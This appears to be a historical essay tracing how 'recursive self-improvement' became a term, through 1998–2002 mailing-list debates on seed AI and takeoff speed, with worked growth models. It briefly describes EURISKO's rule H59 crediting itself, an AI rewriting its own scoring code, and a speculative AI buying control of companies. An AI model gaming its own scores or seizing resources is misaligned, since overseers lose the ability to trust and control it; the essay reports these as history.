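Matt Gingell, who had tried to build AI programs himself, had made a similar criticism that September. He argued that if someone has written a program that can understand and improve itself in new and open-ended ways, "you've solved the interesting part of the problem already". Yudkowsky agreed, calling this "the entire problem of seed AI". He wrote that the program had to be able to "represent, notice, understand and improve on" both the details of its code and its overall design. Both thought a program would need a good deal of intelligence before it could improve itself in this way, so self-improvement would not be a shortcut to AI, at least at the start.

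They disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had a theory of how to get there. Gingell (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, found "a lot of hand waving" in the page's account of how the modules would work together, and said of such intuitions, "it's not science and it's not a theory". Gingell recommended an experiment by a small team, and thought it was probably time to think again if the team got no positive result within a year or so. Plenty of Gingell's own "great" ideas had turned out to be obviously wrong once they were precise enough to program. Yudkowsky thought that small projects were what had held AI back, because they never attempted a whole mind.

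Yudkowsky had no results yet. When Emlyn O'Regan asked in June 1999 whether he had started building the AI, he replied that he first needed massive hardware, volunteer programmers and a computing community with the will to do it. Meanwhile, he was designing a programming language for "scalable" software, which gets better, not just faster, with more computing power. His standard example was Deep Blue, because extra speed let it search further ahead and so play a different kind of chess.

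O'Regan had also asked what the AI would practise on. Yudkowsky thought it needed no simulated world because it already lived in code, the richest environment people had ever found. O'Regan objected that an AI can't optimise itself without some definition of "optimal", which has to come from outside the code. To O'Regan, getting better at getting better had "an unfortunately circular and empty feel to it".

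Yudkowsky replied that self-improvement sounds circular only when described in general terms. In practice, improving a program breaks down into many smaller problems, such as analysing causes or combining designs, and the AI can measure how well each module handles each problem. EURISKO, for example, could apply "examine nearby cases" to "investigate extreme cases" and get "investigate cases close to extremes", a specific new rule that is useful for many tasks besides improving rules.

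This shows that the loop need not be empty, but O'Regan had also asked who decides what counts as better. Lenat had found that scores alone could not settle that for EURISKO, whose rule H59 credited itself. Breaking the work into subproblems gives an AI more scores to check, but if it can rewrite the code that calculates them, it can go wrong in the same way on each subproblem.

### Clemmensen's augmented human

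Dan Clemmensen, another extropian, thought the first self-improving system would include a person. He said so in an essay in April 1996, seven months before "Staring into the Singularity". He later lost the essay, but the Australian writer Damien Broderick had kept a copy and reposted it to SL4 (Broderick 2002, *Paths to the Singularity*). Clemmensen predicted an entity slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and by intelligence he meant "technical creativity". The entity would "rewrite its software to rapidly increase its effective intelligence". This is closer to the later meaning of recursive self-improvement than the chip research that opened Yudkowsky's page.

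Clemmensen called the entity the ">Web" and expected it to consist of one or more people working with a computer system. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions. The computer would store and retrieve information, calculate, and turn the data into a moving picture that a person could take in at a glance, as a flight simulator does. The people would need only a joystick and a microphone to reply. He preferred this route to AI research, which still had "major gaps" to fill, because it needed no breakthrough in the science of the mind and every tool along the way would be useful in itself.

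The most important of these tools were those for writing software. A performance monitor, for instance, shows which parts of a program run most often and are therefore most worth improving. Clemmensen expected the >Web to optimise its use of every computer on the Internet "within a few hours at most" once it was intelligent enough to use such tools on itself. It would then buy control of suitable companies and order new machinery. A human-level planner would need a few days to three weeks for this, but the >Web might need only hours.

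The subject came up again in May 1998. In *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, Clemmensen (1998) gave "a near-zero" probability to an AI with no human component and a large one to a single person with a computer. He also thought a laboratory workgroup was possible and added, with a smiley, that an Internet mailing list was too. By then he thought a mouse and monitor were sufficient hardware and only the software was missing, so he expected the change to be sudden. He compared the computing power on the Internet to a liquid cooled below its freezing point, which stays liquid until someone drops in a seed crystal, in this case the right software, and then freezes all at once.

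Yudkowsky instead ranked AI ahead of enhanced human intelligence. In the *Plan*, he called AI "the best candidate for creating the Singularity" and argued that it would be easier to develop. When asked in December 1998 why anyone should build a seed AI, he answered, "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". He expected their work to destroy the world within a few years.

Anders Sandberg (1998), writing from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, agreed with Clemmensen in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans* that people working with computers were the most likely route to superintelligence, but disagreed that one person or a small group could get there alone. He pointed out that nobody can build a car from scratch, because it takes mining, metalworking, electronics, chemistry and much else, and the knowledge is spread over thousands of people. He thought a superintelligence would probably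 need at least as many fields. A team might use its new software to write better software until the user interface became the bottleneck, and then it would need interface experts. Sandberg thought the process could still be very fast by historical standards, but would take at least a few years and involve many thousands of people.

The person could also be a bottleneck. If human decisions take up half the time each improvement needs, even an infinitely fast computer would only double the pace, unless the pair also found a way to hand over the decisions or improve the person. Clemmensen allowed that the superintelligence might "decouple from its human component", but it would then be the kind of AI he thought too hard to build at the start.

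Clemmensen summed up the disagreement by calling his own view the "spike" and Sandberg's the "swell". On the spike view, one way of amplifying intelligence makes people intelligent enough to find the next one quickly. On the swell view, finding the next one is a hard problem in some other field, and specialists in that field have to solve it. He conceded that the swell "has history on its side", since movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all amplified human intelligence without setting off a spike. Those who believed in the spike replied that history was no guide, because a spike can happen only once. That explains the lack of past examples but isn't a reason to expect a spike.

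## The 1998 dispute over how fast self-improvement would go

Yudkowsky's Transcend Point was the point at which self-improvement would sustain itself, but he had given few reasons to think it would then go quickly. For three weeks in September 1998, Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, pressed him for reasons on the extropian list.

Hanson had already analysed what explosive economic growth would require, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998). For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited more than thirty people, including Good and Minsky, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen people wrote comments, though not Good or Minsky, and Vinge answered them all. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the extropian list.

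### Sharp jumps or many small steps

On 7 September Yudkowsky predicted that a seed AI would get stuck for a while and then make a "sharp snap upwards". Hanson replied that people already had a lot of experience with growing intelligence. By a six-year-old's definition, which is how much someone knows and can do, humans had become vastly more intelligent over the past hundred thousand years. Hanson drew three lessons from this:

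- People make the easiest large improvements first. The harder ones that remain offset the advantage of being smarter.
- Growth is social. The whole world economy improves together, and no creature improves itself alone.
- Large, easy improvements are very rare, so growth comes mainly from many small ones.

Why, then, should an isolated seed AI find "a very long stream of easy big win improvements" in its own design?

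Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because a seed AI would improve itself (his "C" optimised by "C"), which humans had not done. He inferred that its progress would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain in intelligence either produces enough further improvement to keep the process going or doesn't. He thought slow improvement would come only from human programmers or added computing power. Asked what this rested on, he answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work", but nobody had built it, so the design was also a conjecture.

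He also argued that progress came in jumps even without feedback, and that feedback should make the jumps sharper. His examples were modern humans, who had appeared suddenly by evolutionary standards, and AI research, which had produced a few big successes, including EURISKO, in "a vast wasteland of useless failures".

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, pointed out that these were analogies too, and doubted both. He argued that if AI had advanced through half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as an expert. Lenat had concluded after EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now had to collect many small pieces of knowledge. Hanson also argued that the breakthroughs in prehistory had raised the rate at which humans could grow in number and ability without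 causing a sudden jump in either, such as a hundredfold rise in the number of early modern humans within a few years.

Yudkowsky took up the one-page challenge. He summarized EURISKO in one sentence, saying that heuristics which apply to any domain can also apply to heuristics, and so improve themselves. He said the essential insight of general relativity also fits into two sentences, though they take years to understand. This somewhat supports Hanson's side, because if only someone with years of background knowledge can use a big insight, a seed AI needs that background too, and Yudkowsky agreed that much of it consists of small insights. But he thought Lenat was wrong, since Lenat had succeeded with one big idea and then failed with many small ones.

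### Vinge's ranking and Hanson's complaint

On 16 September Hanson forwarded a reply from Vinge. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues for another few years, and once it exists, progress will be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim mentions self-improvement or specifies a speed. Vinge treated speed separately, with three broad possibilities: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, or no recognisable Singularity at all. He then ranked some scenarios from most to least probable, while calling it "really foolish" to bet:

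1. A very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, in which many small processes run across a network.
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Amplified human intelligence, tied with "Metaman", the idea that people and their machines are merging into a single global organism.

Vinge's two favourites were therefore nearly opposites. He expected Metaman to bring a very "gentle" takeoff, and recalled someone at a 1982 AI conference saying that it had happened centuries ago. He thought amplified human intelligence might develop slowly at first and then explosively. He also saw a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff through AI.

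In his earlier written replies, Vinge had explained how the second scenario might come about. He made up a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Increasing that power from a thousand times some baseline to a million times would then only double what the software could do. He didn't claim that the law was true, and admitted he hadn't said how to measure a program's effectiveness. He suggested watching how engineers built large systems. He would bet on the Counterpoint if they kept using deterministic methods, and on the Singularity if they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology. He expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer".

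This was too loose for Hanson. He had picked Vinge's version so that everyone would discuss one definite claim, rather than what he called "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". He now concluded that Vinge's opinions about speed were not part of Vinge's concept, and that Vinge would not defend them. Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken, because he saw the Singularity as an event that would happen to Earth and Vinge as only "the person who noticed it".

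Yudkowsky now seemed to Hanson the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth. Hanson asked him which other cases of growing intelligence he would accept as relevant, and suggested the biosphere, the world economy, animal learning, cities, science and computer hardware, among others. "None, of course", Yudkowsky replied. He hypothesized that intelligence would go very quickly from about five times the human level to nanotechnology and billions of times the human level. He added that the valid reasons for believing this were "accessible only through technical knowledge".

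Hanson (1998), in a later message also headed *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that a technical argument would have to define "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" more precisely. He also found "billions of times human" unclear, because computers already did arithmetic that much faster than people. Hanson proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker could earn, and dating the change by economic growth rates. Yudkowsky could reject these measures, but he would have to supply others. Without any measures, a takeoff lasting a week and one lasting a century could both count as confirming the prediction.

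### Feedback as an equation

On 24 September Hanson tried to express Yudkowsky's argument mathematically. He used *P*, *O* and *I* for the AI's computing power, optimisation and intelligence, much the same three quantities that Yudkowsky had used. In this version, how fast the AI can improve any one of them depends on the current level of all three. For example, if the AI spends all its time on improving its intelligence, then *I*′ = *C*(*P*, *O*, *I*), where *I*′ is the rate at which intelligence grows and *C* is an unknown function.

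Yudkowsky (1998) replied "Exactly" in *Fwd: AI big wins*. He kept *P* constant because he expected chip research to come late in the process. The AI uses each gain in intelligence to make the next, and what matters is how large the sum of the gains becomes. He argued that for any reasonable function *f*, the equation *y*′ = *f*(*y*) gives "a curve which is either flat or sharp".

This is mathematically wrong. Suppose an AI four times as intelligent improves twice as fast, so that *f*(*y*) is the square root of *y*. Its intelligence then grows roughly with the square of time, which is neither flat nor sharp. If it improves four times as fast, growth is exponential, and if it improves sixteen times as fast, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. The AI feeds its gains back into itself in all three cases. Hanson made the point using the curve of *C* against intelligence. If each extra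 unit of intelligence adds less to the rate of improvement than the one before (a concave curve), growth is slower than exponential. If each adds more (a convex curve), growth is faster than exponential, though it "may still be very slow for a long time". He asked why a strongly convex curve was more realistic.

Yudkowsky had offered one convex example, *t*′ = *e*^*t*, for a world in which technology raises intelligence and intelligence speeds up technology. In this example, *t* reaches infinity in finite time. Hanson replied that the general form is *t*′ = *ae*^(*b*(*t* + *c*)), which could still take centuries to produce substantial growth, depending on the constants. For instance, if *t* starts at 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, *t* reaches infinity after 1/*a* years, which is one year if *a* is 1 and 500 years if *a* is 0.002.

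Yudkowsky agreed that his equation was "just as worthless" as the argument from Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. He had never put much weight on such formulas. Two weeks earlier he had offered *y*′ = *P*(*y*), in which the rate of progress depends on the level already reached, to show how a seed AI differs from evolution. He had said then that he would bet all his worldly possessions against an AI following it.

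Yudkowsky also argued that progress would come in jumps because an AI can't keep using the same trick, any more than someone can shrink the whole of Usenet to one byte by compressing it again and again. After a small gain, the same method will probably find nothing more, but a large gain may free enough computing power for the AI to redesign itself, which may lead to another large gain. Because computers and brains work at such different speeds, he thought it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if a jump took just long enough to look like steady progress to people.

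He allowed one exception, that human programmers might be able to work only on changes that happened on a human timescale. The projects they persisted with would then tend to move at that pace. Even without this exception, the argument makes only one range of speeds unlikely, and gives no reason to expect self-improvement to take hours rather than centuries.

### Ten per cent at a time

Hanson answered the same day with his own model, in which the AI always has a list of ideas for improving itself and some indication of which are the most promising. He adopted Yudkowsky's all-or-nothing picture and assumed that each idea either fails completely or makes the AI 10% better. The AI evaluates ideas and implements the good ones, and it does both faster as it improves. But it tries the easiest and most promising ideas first, so over time it has to go through more ideas to find one that works, and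 those that work take more effort to implement. Hanson asked, "So why should AI abilities get better faster than the problems get harder?"

"Now that's the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" Yudkowsky wrote. Neither of them gave the model any numbers beyond the 10%, so the others in this example are invented. Suppose each success multiplies the AI's working speed by 1.1 and takes *g* times as much work as the one before, including work on ideas that fail. The first success takes 10 days. Each later one takes *g*/1.1 times as long as the one before, so successes come faster and faster if *g* is below 1.1 and more and more slowly if it is above.

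With *g* = 1.05, the work gets harder more slowly than the AI gets faster. The steps take 10, 9.5, 9.1 days and so on. Infinitely many steps take 220 days in total, at which point the AI's speed becomes infinite in theory. With *g* = 1.1, every step takes 10 days and speed grows exponentially, doubling about every 73 days. With *g* = 1.2, the steps get longer, and the twentieth takes 52 days. Speed still rises without limit, but only slightly faster than linearly.

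| Extra work per success | Speed after 100 days | After 200 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (*g* = 1.05) | 3.5 times | 129 times | infinite since day 220 |
| 10% (*g* = 1.1) | 2.6 times | 6.7 times | 31 times |
| 20% (*g* = 1.2) | 1.9 times | 2.9 times | 4.6 times |

The AI improves itself in all three cases, so recursion alone does not determine the speed. The *r* of the earlier examples does not determine it either, because it is 1.1 in every row. Each success adds 10% to a larger total, so each gain is 1.1 times the size of the last. That is enough to keep the gains coming, as Yudkowsky required at the Transcend Point, but the time each one takes can still differ. After 100 days an observer might not be able to tell the first two cases apart, since one AI is 3.5 times as fast as it was at the start and the other 2.6 times.

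The model is a simplification. Real improvements vary in size, their difficulty doesn't rise by a fixed percentage, and the supply of ideas may run out. Some of the work may not speed up with the AI. If every change needs a two-day test, no step can take less than two days, and the AI no longer reaches infinite speed on day 220. The AI in the model also gets no help from anyone else, although Hanson thought most growth was social. Yudkowsky objected to another simplification, that the AI gets faster but never has better ideas.

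### A new list for a smarter AI

Yudkowsky accepted that an AI at any one level of intelligence would make quick progress and then slow down, as AM and EURISKO had. He expected each version of a seed AI either to achieve everything it could within hours or to get stuck in a run that would take centuries. Either way, the programmers would adjust it and restart it. He thought the important question was whether one level of intelligence could reach the next.

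He thought human science progressed steadily because scientists differ so much. When the others get stuck, a genius eventually comes along, and geniuses also run out of new insights. He contrasted this with an imagined world in which all physicists had the same ability. They would not discover Newton's theory of gravity until all of them were Newtons, and they would then stay Newtons for centuries, until all of them became Einsteins. He argued that an AI would be more like that society because it is a single mind. He also compared it to someone climbing a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. A climber who can't reach the next rung in the first few tries will probably hang there until a person gives them a boost.

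Hanson replied that the same problem arises at the higher level, because programmers also have a list of possible changes to an AI's basic architecture and try the best ones first. In a second message, headed *Fwd: AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) explained that he meant the levels an AI pushes itself through, not those its programmers try. He argued that after every jump in intelligence, the AI can think of ideas that were previously beyond it and write a new list. If no new list comes, the jump was too small and the AI is stuck. He wrote that Hanson was probably right about each list, but that explosive growth could come from the interaction between the lists and the mind that writes them.

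Extending the invented numbers shows how much this might matter. In the slowest of the three cases, *g* = 1.2, the AI works 2.6 times as fast after ten successes as it did at the start. If it then writes a new list after every ten successes, and each new list takes no more work than the first, it finishes the first list in 153 days, the second in 59 and the third in 23. The whole series adds up to about 248 days, so even this case becomes an explosion.

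But each new list may be harder than the last. If the work grows by a factor of 2.6 each time, every list takes 153 days and growth is only exponential. If it grows by more than that, each list takes longer than the one before. Yudkowsky had found a real gap in the model, since a mind that gets better ideas can avoid the slowdown Hanson described, but he had not shown that the ideas would improve faster than the problems became harder.

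By 28 September Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky were "going in circles". He granted that an AI could add ideas to its list and rank them again as it progressed, but said that many of the other growing systems he had named could do the same, and they had rarely grown faster than exponentially. He said there was always a "potential" for explosive growth and asked whether Yudkowsky had any arguments for expecting it in this case. They debated the subject again in 2008, and Yudkowsky later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the key issue was the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence a mind gains by using what it has to improve itself.

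## The phrase becomes a defined term, 2000 to 2002

Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued for three weeks about a process that had no settled name. Yudkowsky mostly called it self-enhancement, and fifteen months later he still had no short name for it. In *Whose fault are the infinities?*, a question to the extropian list, Yudkowsky (1999) credited Vinge and Good with the "positive-feedback side of the Singularity", which he explained as "the effect of enhanced intelligence on intelligence enhancement". He asked whether he was the first to suggest that this effect might go to infinity. His explanation would serve as a definition of recursive self-improvement, but the earliest known use of the term is from 2001.

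### "Self-swallowing" programs

At about the same time, Yudkowsky was writing *The Plan to Singularity*, a plan to build a seed AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He started from the finished AI and worked backwards to tools that a few programmers could start building immediately. The plan's stages show why he thought a program could rewrite itself completely and still not take off.

The first tools were a programming language called Flare and a framework for AI programs called Aicore, whose first version would have "at least as much reflexivity as Eurisko". Later, programs around the world would use a "Planetary AI Pool" to trade the heuristics they had found. Yudkowsky worried that the pool would collect all the easy gains in its first two days and then produce nothing interesting. The next tool was a "self-optimizing compiler", an idea he credited to Clemmensen. It would understand programs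 both as people write them and as machines run them, so an AI could read and speed up every part of its own code. Yudkowsky called such programs "self-swallowing".

He did not think this would be enough. In his view, a program could repeatedly work on all of itself without becoming much more intelligent. At the next stage the AI might replace as much of its code as possible with versions it had written itself, but he still expected only "a superbly optimized design", perhaps with some new tricks. The AI would probably not be able to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. "Reflexivity and circularity create the raw material for Transcendence", he wrote, but starting it would take "a fundamental spark of creativity". He left that to the last AI in the series, Elisson.

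By April 2001 Yudkowsky had dropped most of the schedule. In a note at the top of the *Plan*, he reduced it to three stages of a seed AI, which one private team would build.

### The earliest known use

On 15 June 2001, Yudkowsky released *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length document about giving an AI goals that are good for people. It contains the exact phrase, and its glossary defines a seed AI as "An AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement".

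This is the earliest use found so far, but Yudkowsky may well have written the phrase before. He had put a draft online in January 2001 as part of "Coding a Transhuman AI", and a fuller draft began to circulate among transhumanists in April. On 18 May he split the text into *Creating Friendly AI* and a companion, "General Intelligence and Seed AI". He could have added the phrase at any of these points or earlier. Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI called Webmind, had read version 2.2 of "Coding a Transhuman AI" by October 2000, according to a message Yudkowsky sent that month.

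The surviving PDF of *Creating Friendly AI* is also a later copy. It links to a web page archived in May 2011, and its bibliography includes a paper from 2002. Whoever prepared the file could have changed the glossary too, but that seems unlikely, because *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave almost the same definition the following year. It described a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

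*Levels of Organization* is a long chapter on what a general intelligence would have to consist of. The manuscript has a 2002 copyright line and refers to "a personal computer circa 2002". It also lists the book it was written for as *Real AI*, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing and which came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

Because the chapter wasn't printed until 2007, the term has come to look six years younger than it is. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arranged definitions by date of publication and credited the term to that chapter. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) also cites works from 2007 for it, one by Yudkowsky and one by Stephen Omohundro. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the right date, citing Yudkowsky's work of both 2001 and 2007. It attributes to him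 a definition of RSI as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its ability at its tasks. That fairly summarizes what he argued in 2002, but the 2001 glossary doesn't state it explicitly.

The dated messages and documents show how often the wording changed:

| Date | Wording | Where |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | "self-enhancing", "domino enhancement" | Yudkowsky, announcing "Coding a Transhuman AI" |
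| September 1999 | "self-improving AI" | Finney, on Perry's program |
| December 1999 | "positive-feedback side of the Singularity" | Yudkowsky, to the extropians |
| 1999 to 2000 | "re-redesigning", "self-swallowing" | Yudkowsky, in the *Plan* |
| May 2000 | "self-improving" | Yudkowsky, announcing version 2.0a to the extropians |
| May 2000 | "self-modifying" | Yudkowsky, announcing it to the Foresight Institute |
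| June 2001 | "recursive self-improvement" | Yudkowsky, in the glossary |
| February 2002 | "recursively self-enhancing" | Yudkowsky, on SL4 |
| 2002 | "recursive self-improvement" and "recursive self-enhancement" | Yudkowsky, in *Levels of Organization* |

The last two rows suggest that Yudkowsky treated "improvement" and "enhancement" as synonyms. The lasting change was adding "recursive". Programmers already knew the word, so they would have understood roughly what he meant.

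### What the glossary left undefined

Yudkowsky listed "self-improvement" and "recursive self-improvement" separately, so he presumably thought they were different, but his glossary has no entry for either. For more on seed AI, it refers the reader to section 1.1 of "General Intelligence and Seed AI", which is the most likely place for a fuller explanation.

Yudkowsky gave some idea of the difference in another entry, "LISP tokens", which mentioned the early stages of an AI, "where self-improvement is mostly blind". Plain self-improvement could therefore include changes that a program makes without understanding them, as EURISKO did when it swapped equality tests in its own code. The recursive kind presumably also had to make the program better at finding the next change. In the 2002 definition, Yudkowsky removed the overlap by replacing the middle term with "self-modification". The AI now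 understands itself, changes itself, and so gets better at both.

The most informative entry is "Singularity-safed", Yudkowsky's term for a system in which a hard takeoff could start suddenly without automatically causing catastrophe. He gave three kinds. The first is a mature AI whose benevolent goals are complete enough to survive the jump in intelligence. The second is a young AI instructed to slow down and ask for directions. The third is "Any recursively self-improving AI, no matter how primitive", with a "controlled ascent" feature, which saves the AI's state and halts it if its improvement suddenly accelerates.

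A recursively self-improving AI could therefore be primitive. It could also improve itself at an unremarkable pace for some time, since the safeguard would be useless if recursion always triggered it immediately. In terms of the earlier examples, *r* could be well below 1.

Yudkowsky covered the speed of improvement and the level of intelligence reached in separate entries, "hard takeoff" and "superintelligence", so someone could use "recursive self-improvement" in its 2001 sense without expecting either.

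### Goertzel's slow AI

By Yudkowsky's account, Goertzel expected superhuman intelligence without the hard takeoff. In October 2000 Yudkowsky told the extropians that Goertzel "currently seems to be thinking" of an AI that would pass human intelligence but become more intelligent slowly, and still operate within a human economy. Yudkowsky wrote this before the two had discussed the subject in depth. They had traded comments on SL4, which was evidently already running, but he was waiting to read Goertzel's new documents on Webmind's design.

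Goertzel's scenario has something in common with Hanson's view that growth is social. An AI working in a human economy would depend on other people's hardware, customers and discoveries, which might not speed up when the AI did.

Yudkowsky hoped to convince Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely or, failing that, that it made sense to "overdesign for that scenario". Goertzel could accept the second point without the first, because even someone who thought a rapid rise had only a one in ten chance could want safeguards that would work if it happened.

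By the following May, Yudkowsky was arguing that a slow rise was unstable. Finney had pointed out that an AI that needs the Internet's computing power to become superhuman might have to be superhuman already to redesign itself to run there, because the Internet is poorly suited to running an AI. Finney also gave Yudkowsky's answer, that the AI would need superhuman ability only in software architecture and could be an "idiot savant" at everything else. Yudkowsky replied that he had originally been talking about a "Slow Singularity", and that the threshold for one was higher than the threshold for a hard takeoff, so any AI capable of bringing about the slow version would already have passed the threshold for the fast one.

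This assumes that redesigning an AI is easier than doing whatever a slow Singularity requires. If it is harder, AIs could do a lot of ordinary work for years before any became good at designing AI, and Goertzel's scenario would be stable after all.

### Strong and weak self-improvement

In February 2002, in an SL4 discussion of milestones for a seed AI, Goertzel compared three grades of self-modification to what a brain might do:

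1. The basic ways of learning and storing knowledge stay fixed, but the higher-level ones change with experience. Human brains work like this.
2. An "uber-brain" can add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals.
3. A brain can rebuild itself molecule by molecule and replace its neurons with entirely different structures.

Goertzel called the scheme crude and thought a mathematical version was possible ("Maybe next month!"). Yudkowsky replied with an excerpt that distinguished "strongly" from "weakly" self-improving processes. He didn't give its source, but it is probably from a draft of *Levels of Organization*, since a section of that chapter makes the same argument in different words.

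In the finished chapter, Yudkowsky divided any self-improvement process into an *improver* and a *content base*, the thing it improves. In weak self-improvement, the improver's intelligence stays roughly constant, though the content base can still grow faster and faster because its parts reinforce each other. In strong self-improvement, improvements to the content base also make the improver more intelligent.

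He gave two examples of the weak kind. In human evolution, the improver is natural selection and the content base is the genes. Each adaptation for intelligence or language made new designs possible, and often increased selection pressure for more intelligence and language. Evolution therefore sped up, but natural selection worked as before. In human culture, the improver is the brain and the content base is knowledge. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so it has grown exponentially, but there has been too little time for it to change the brain significantly.

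A seed AI would be a strong case because its content base includes the code it thinks with. In the sorting example, the optimiser that works only on the sorter is a weak process, while the one that also improves itself is strong.

"Strong" does not refer to speed, and Yudkowsky warned against inferring from the roughly exponential growth of both weak examples that a seed AI would do at least as well. Evolution and human brains were powerful improvers from the start, whereas a seed AI begins as a very weak one. Its growth might therefore be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

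Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose a body of human knowledge grows by 10% a year, doubling about every seven years. An AI starts by improving at only 0.1% a year, but that rate rises in proportion to its ability. Its ability doubles after 500 years, again after another 250 and a third time after another 125. The AI falls further behind human knowledge for centuries, then overtakes it and every other exponential curve, because its ability mathematically reaches infinity after 1,000 years. If the rate stopped rising at 1% a year, the AI would never catch up, even though it had improved its ability to improve itself.

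The distinction also gave Yudkowsky a reason for having rejected all of Hanson's comparisons in 1998. The improver stays the same in those other growing systems, so their history can't show whether a strong process, such as a seed AI improving itself, would be slow or fast.

The boundary between the improver and the content base is also unclear. Yudkowsky counted the brain as the improver and everything people learn as content. But writing and the scientific method have changed how people make discoveries. If they count as part of the improver, human culture is partly a strong process. Hanson had made much the same point about culture in 1998.

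Goertzel's first grade raises the same problem. Yudkowsky equated it with weak self-improvement, or ordinary learning, and the other two grades with strong self-improvement. He described the second grade as consciously modifying cognitive content and the third as consciously modifying source code. But the first grade already includes changes to higher-level ways of learning. EURISKO, for example, wrote rules for writing better rules while the Lisp system underneath stayed the same. It would probably fall in Goertzel's first grade and so count as weak, but by Yudkowsky's own definition it was slightly strong, because some of its gains made it better at improving itself.

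### Recursion by degrees

*Levels of Organization* later deals with this better, because it lets self-improvement build up one component at a time. Suppose the programmers write an AI's memory system and the AI then improves it. The AI has now partly designed its own memory system. If anything later makes the AI more intelligent, it can improve the memory system again. Yudkowsky called the AI's growing share in its own design "self-encapsulation". The second improvement need not lead to a third, and if the AI has taken over only a few small components, the programmers' work will matter far more than the AI's improvements to itself.

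He then described four stages, or "epochs", of self-improvement:

1. The AI applies a limited set of rigid routines. Once they have found everything they can, it stops.
2. The AI searches for improvements. More computing power finds a few more of them, but the cost rises exponentially while the gains rise only linearly, and they are all of a few kinds.
3. The AI always has many possible improvements in view, though they may be minor. Only the programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds.
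4. The AI's own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to see new kinds.

Only the fourth clearly has the loop that "recursive" describes, and that loop works only "sometimes". Yudkowsky left a further stage off the list because it led to subjects that AI researchers considered taboo. In this stage, which he called "open-ended self-improvement", the AI can continue without its programmers, because by the time it has used up the improvements it can see, it is intelligent enough to see more. This is the same as the Transcend Point of 1998. Recursive self-improvement therefore begins before it can sustain itself.

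A separate scale in the chapter compares the AI's contribution with the programmers'. At an early stage, the AI improves a few components, and these improvements together are useful "only as a measurement of progress". At a much later stage, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time, so self-improvement could reach an advanced stage with people still doing most of the work.

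Yudkowsky did not use the term consistently. In his 2001 usage, even a primitive AI could be recursively self-improving, but in the chapter, "true recursive self-improvement" begins only after an AI has considerable general intelligence and understands how its parts work together. He wrote that "fully recursive" self-enhancement had no counterpart in any known process, but near the end he contrasted "weakly recursive" with "strongly recursive" self-improvement, which suggests that evolution and culture are also recursive, to a lesser degree. The qualifiers "true", "fully" and "strongly" imply that the property comes in degrees, but he did not say how much of it a system needs to count as recursively self-improving.

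Yudkowsky thought seed AI would come before recursive self-improvement, which he called "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He and Gingell had agreed on this in 1999. He allowed that evolution had produced general intelligence without any foresight, so a process with no general intelligence might in theory produce it too, but he did not recommend trying it.

Yudkowsky returned to his 1998 image of a ladder to discuss the speed of self-improvement. He also compared a series of self-improvements to a row of dominoes, an image that goes back to "domino enhancement" in the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI". Knowing how hard the first domino falls isn't enough to predict how many will follow, because that depends on how the others stand. He had been far more confident in 1998, but now admitted that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement would begin or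 how fast it would then go.

He still saw no reason to expect an AI to stay near human level for long. He argued that humans are just the first species intelligent enough to ask the question, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if every limit on AI fell exactly at human level. Hardware also improves far faster than brains. By his figures, the capacity of the prefrontal cortex grew sixfold in the five million years that led to modern humans, while computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

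These are good reasons to doubt that AI would stop at human level, but they don't show that it would pass that level quickly. Yudkowsky granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware. An AI that improved steadily for twenty years would also pass human level without stopping, and so would Goertzel's slow AI.

The new term did not immediately replace the older descriptions. In April 2002 an extropian posting as spike66 recalled a discussion of soft and hard takeoffs at the Extro 5 conference. In the hardest kind, spike66 wrote, the AI "writes all the necessary software itself" in the last few minutes before the Singularity, without human guidance. Yudkowsky replied, but neither he nor spike66 called this recursive self-improvement.

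## The SL4 wiki and later community glossaries

SL4 had a wiki by May 2004. If it had an entry on "recursive self-improvement", no copy has been found. The wiki's address no longer opens, searches don't turn up an entry, and subscribers who argued over the term in four messages from 2008 didn't mention one. Cunningham's chronology takes its definitions from 28 papers, books, talks and essays, but not from any wiki.

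The messages show that by 2008 a subscriber could put "RSI" in a subject line and expect others to understand it, but that subscribers had not agreed on a definition precise enough to decide whether anyone had ever built an example.

### Mahoney's challenge

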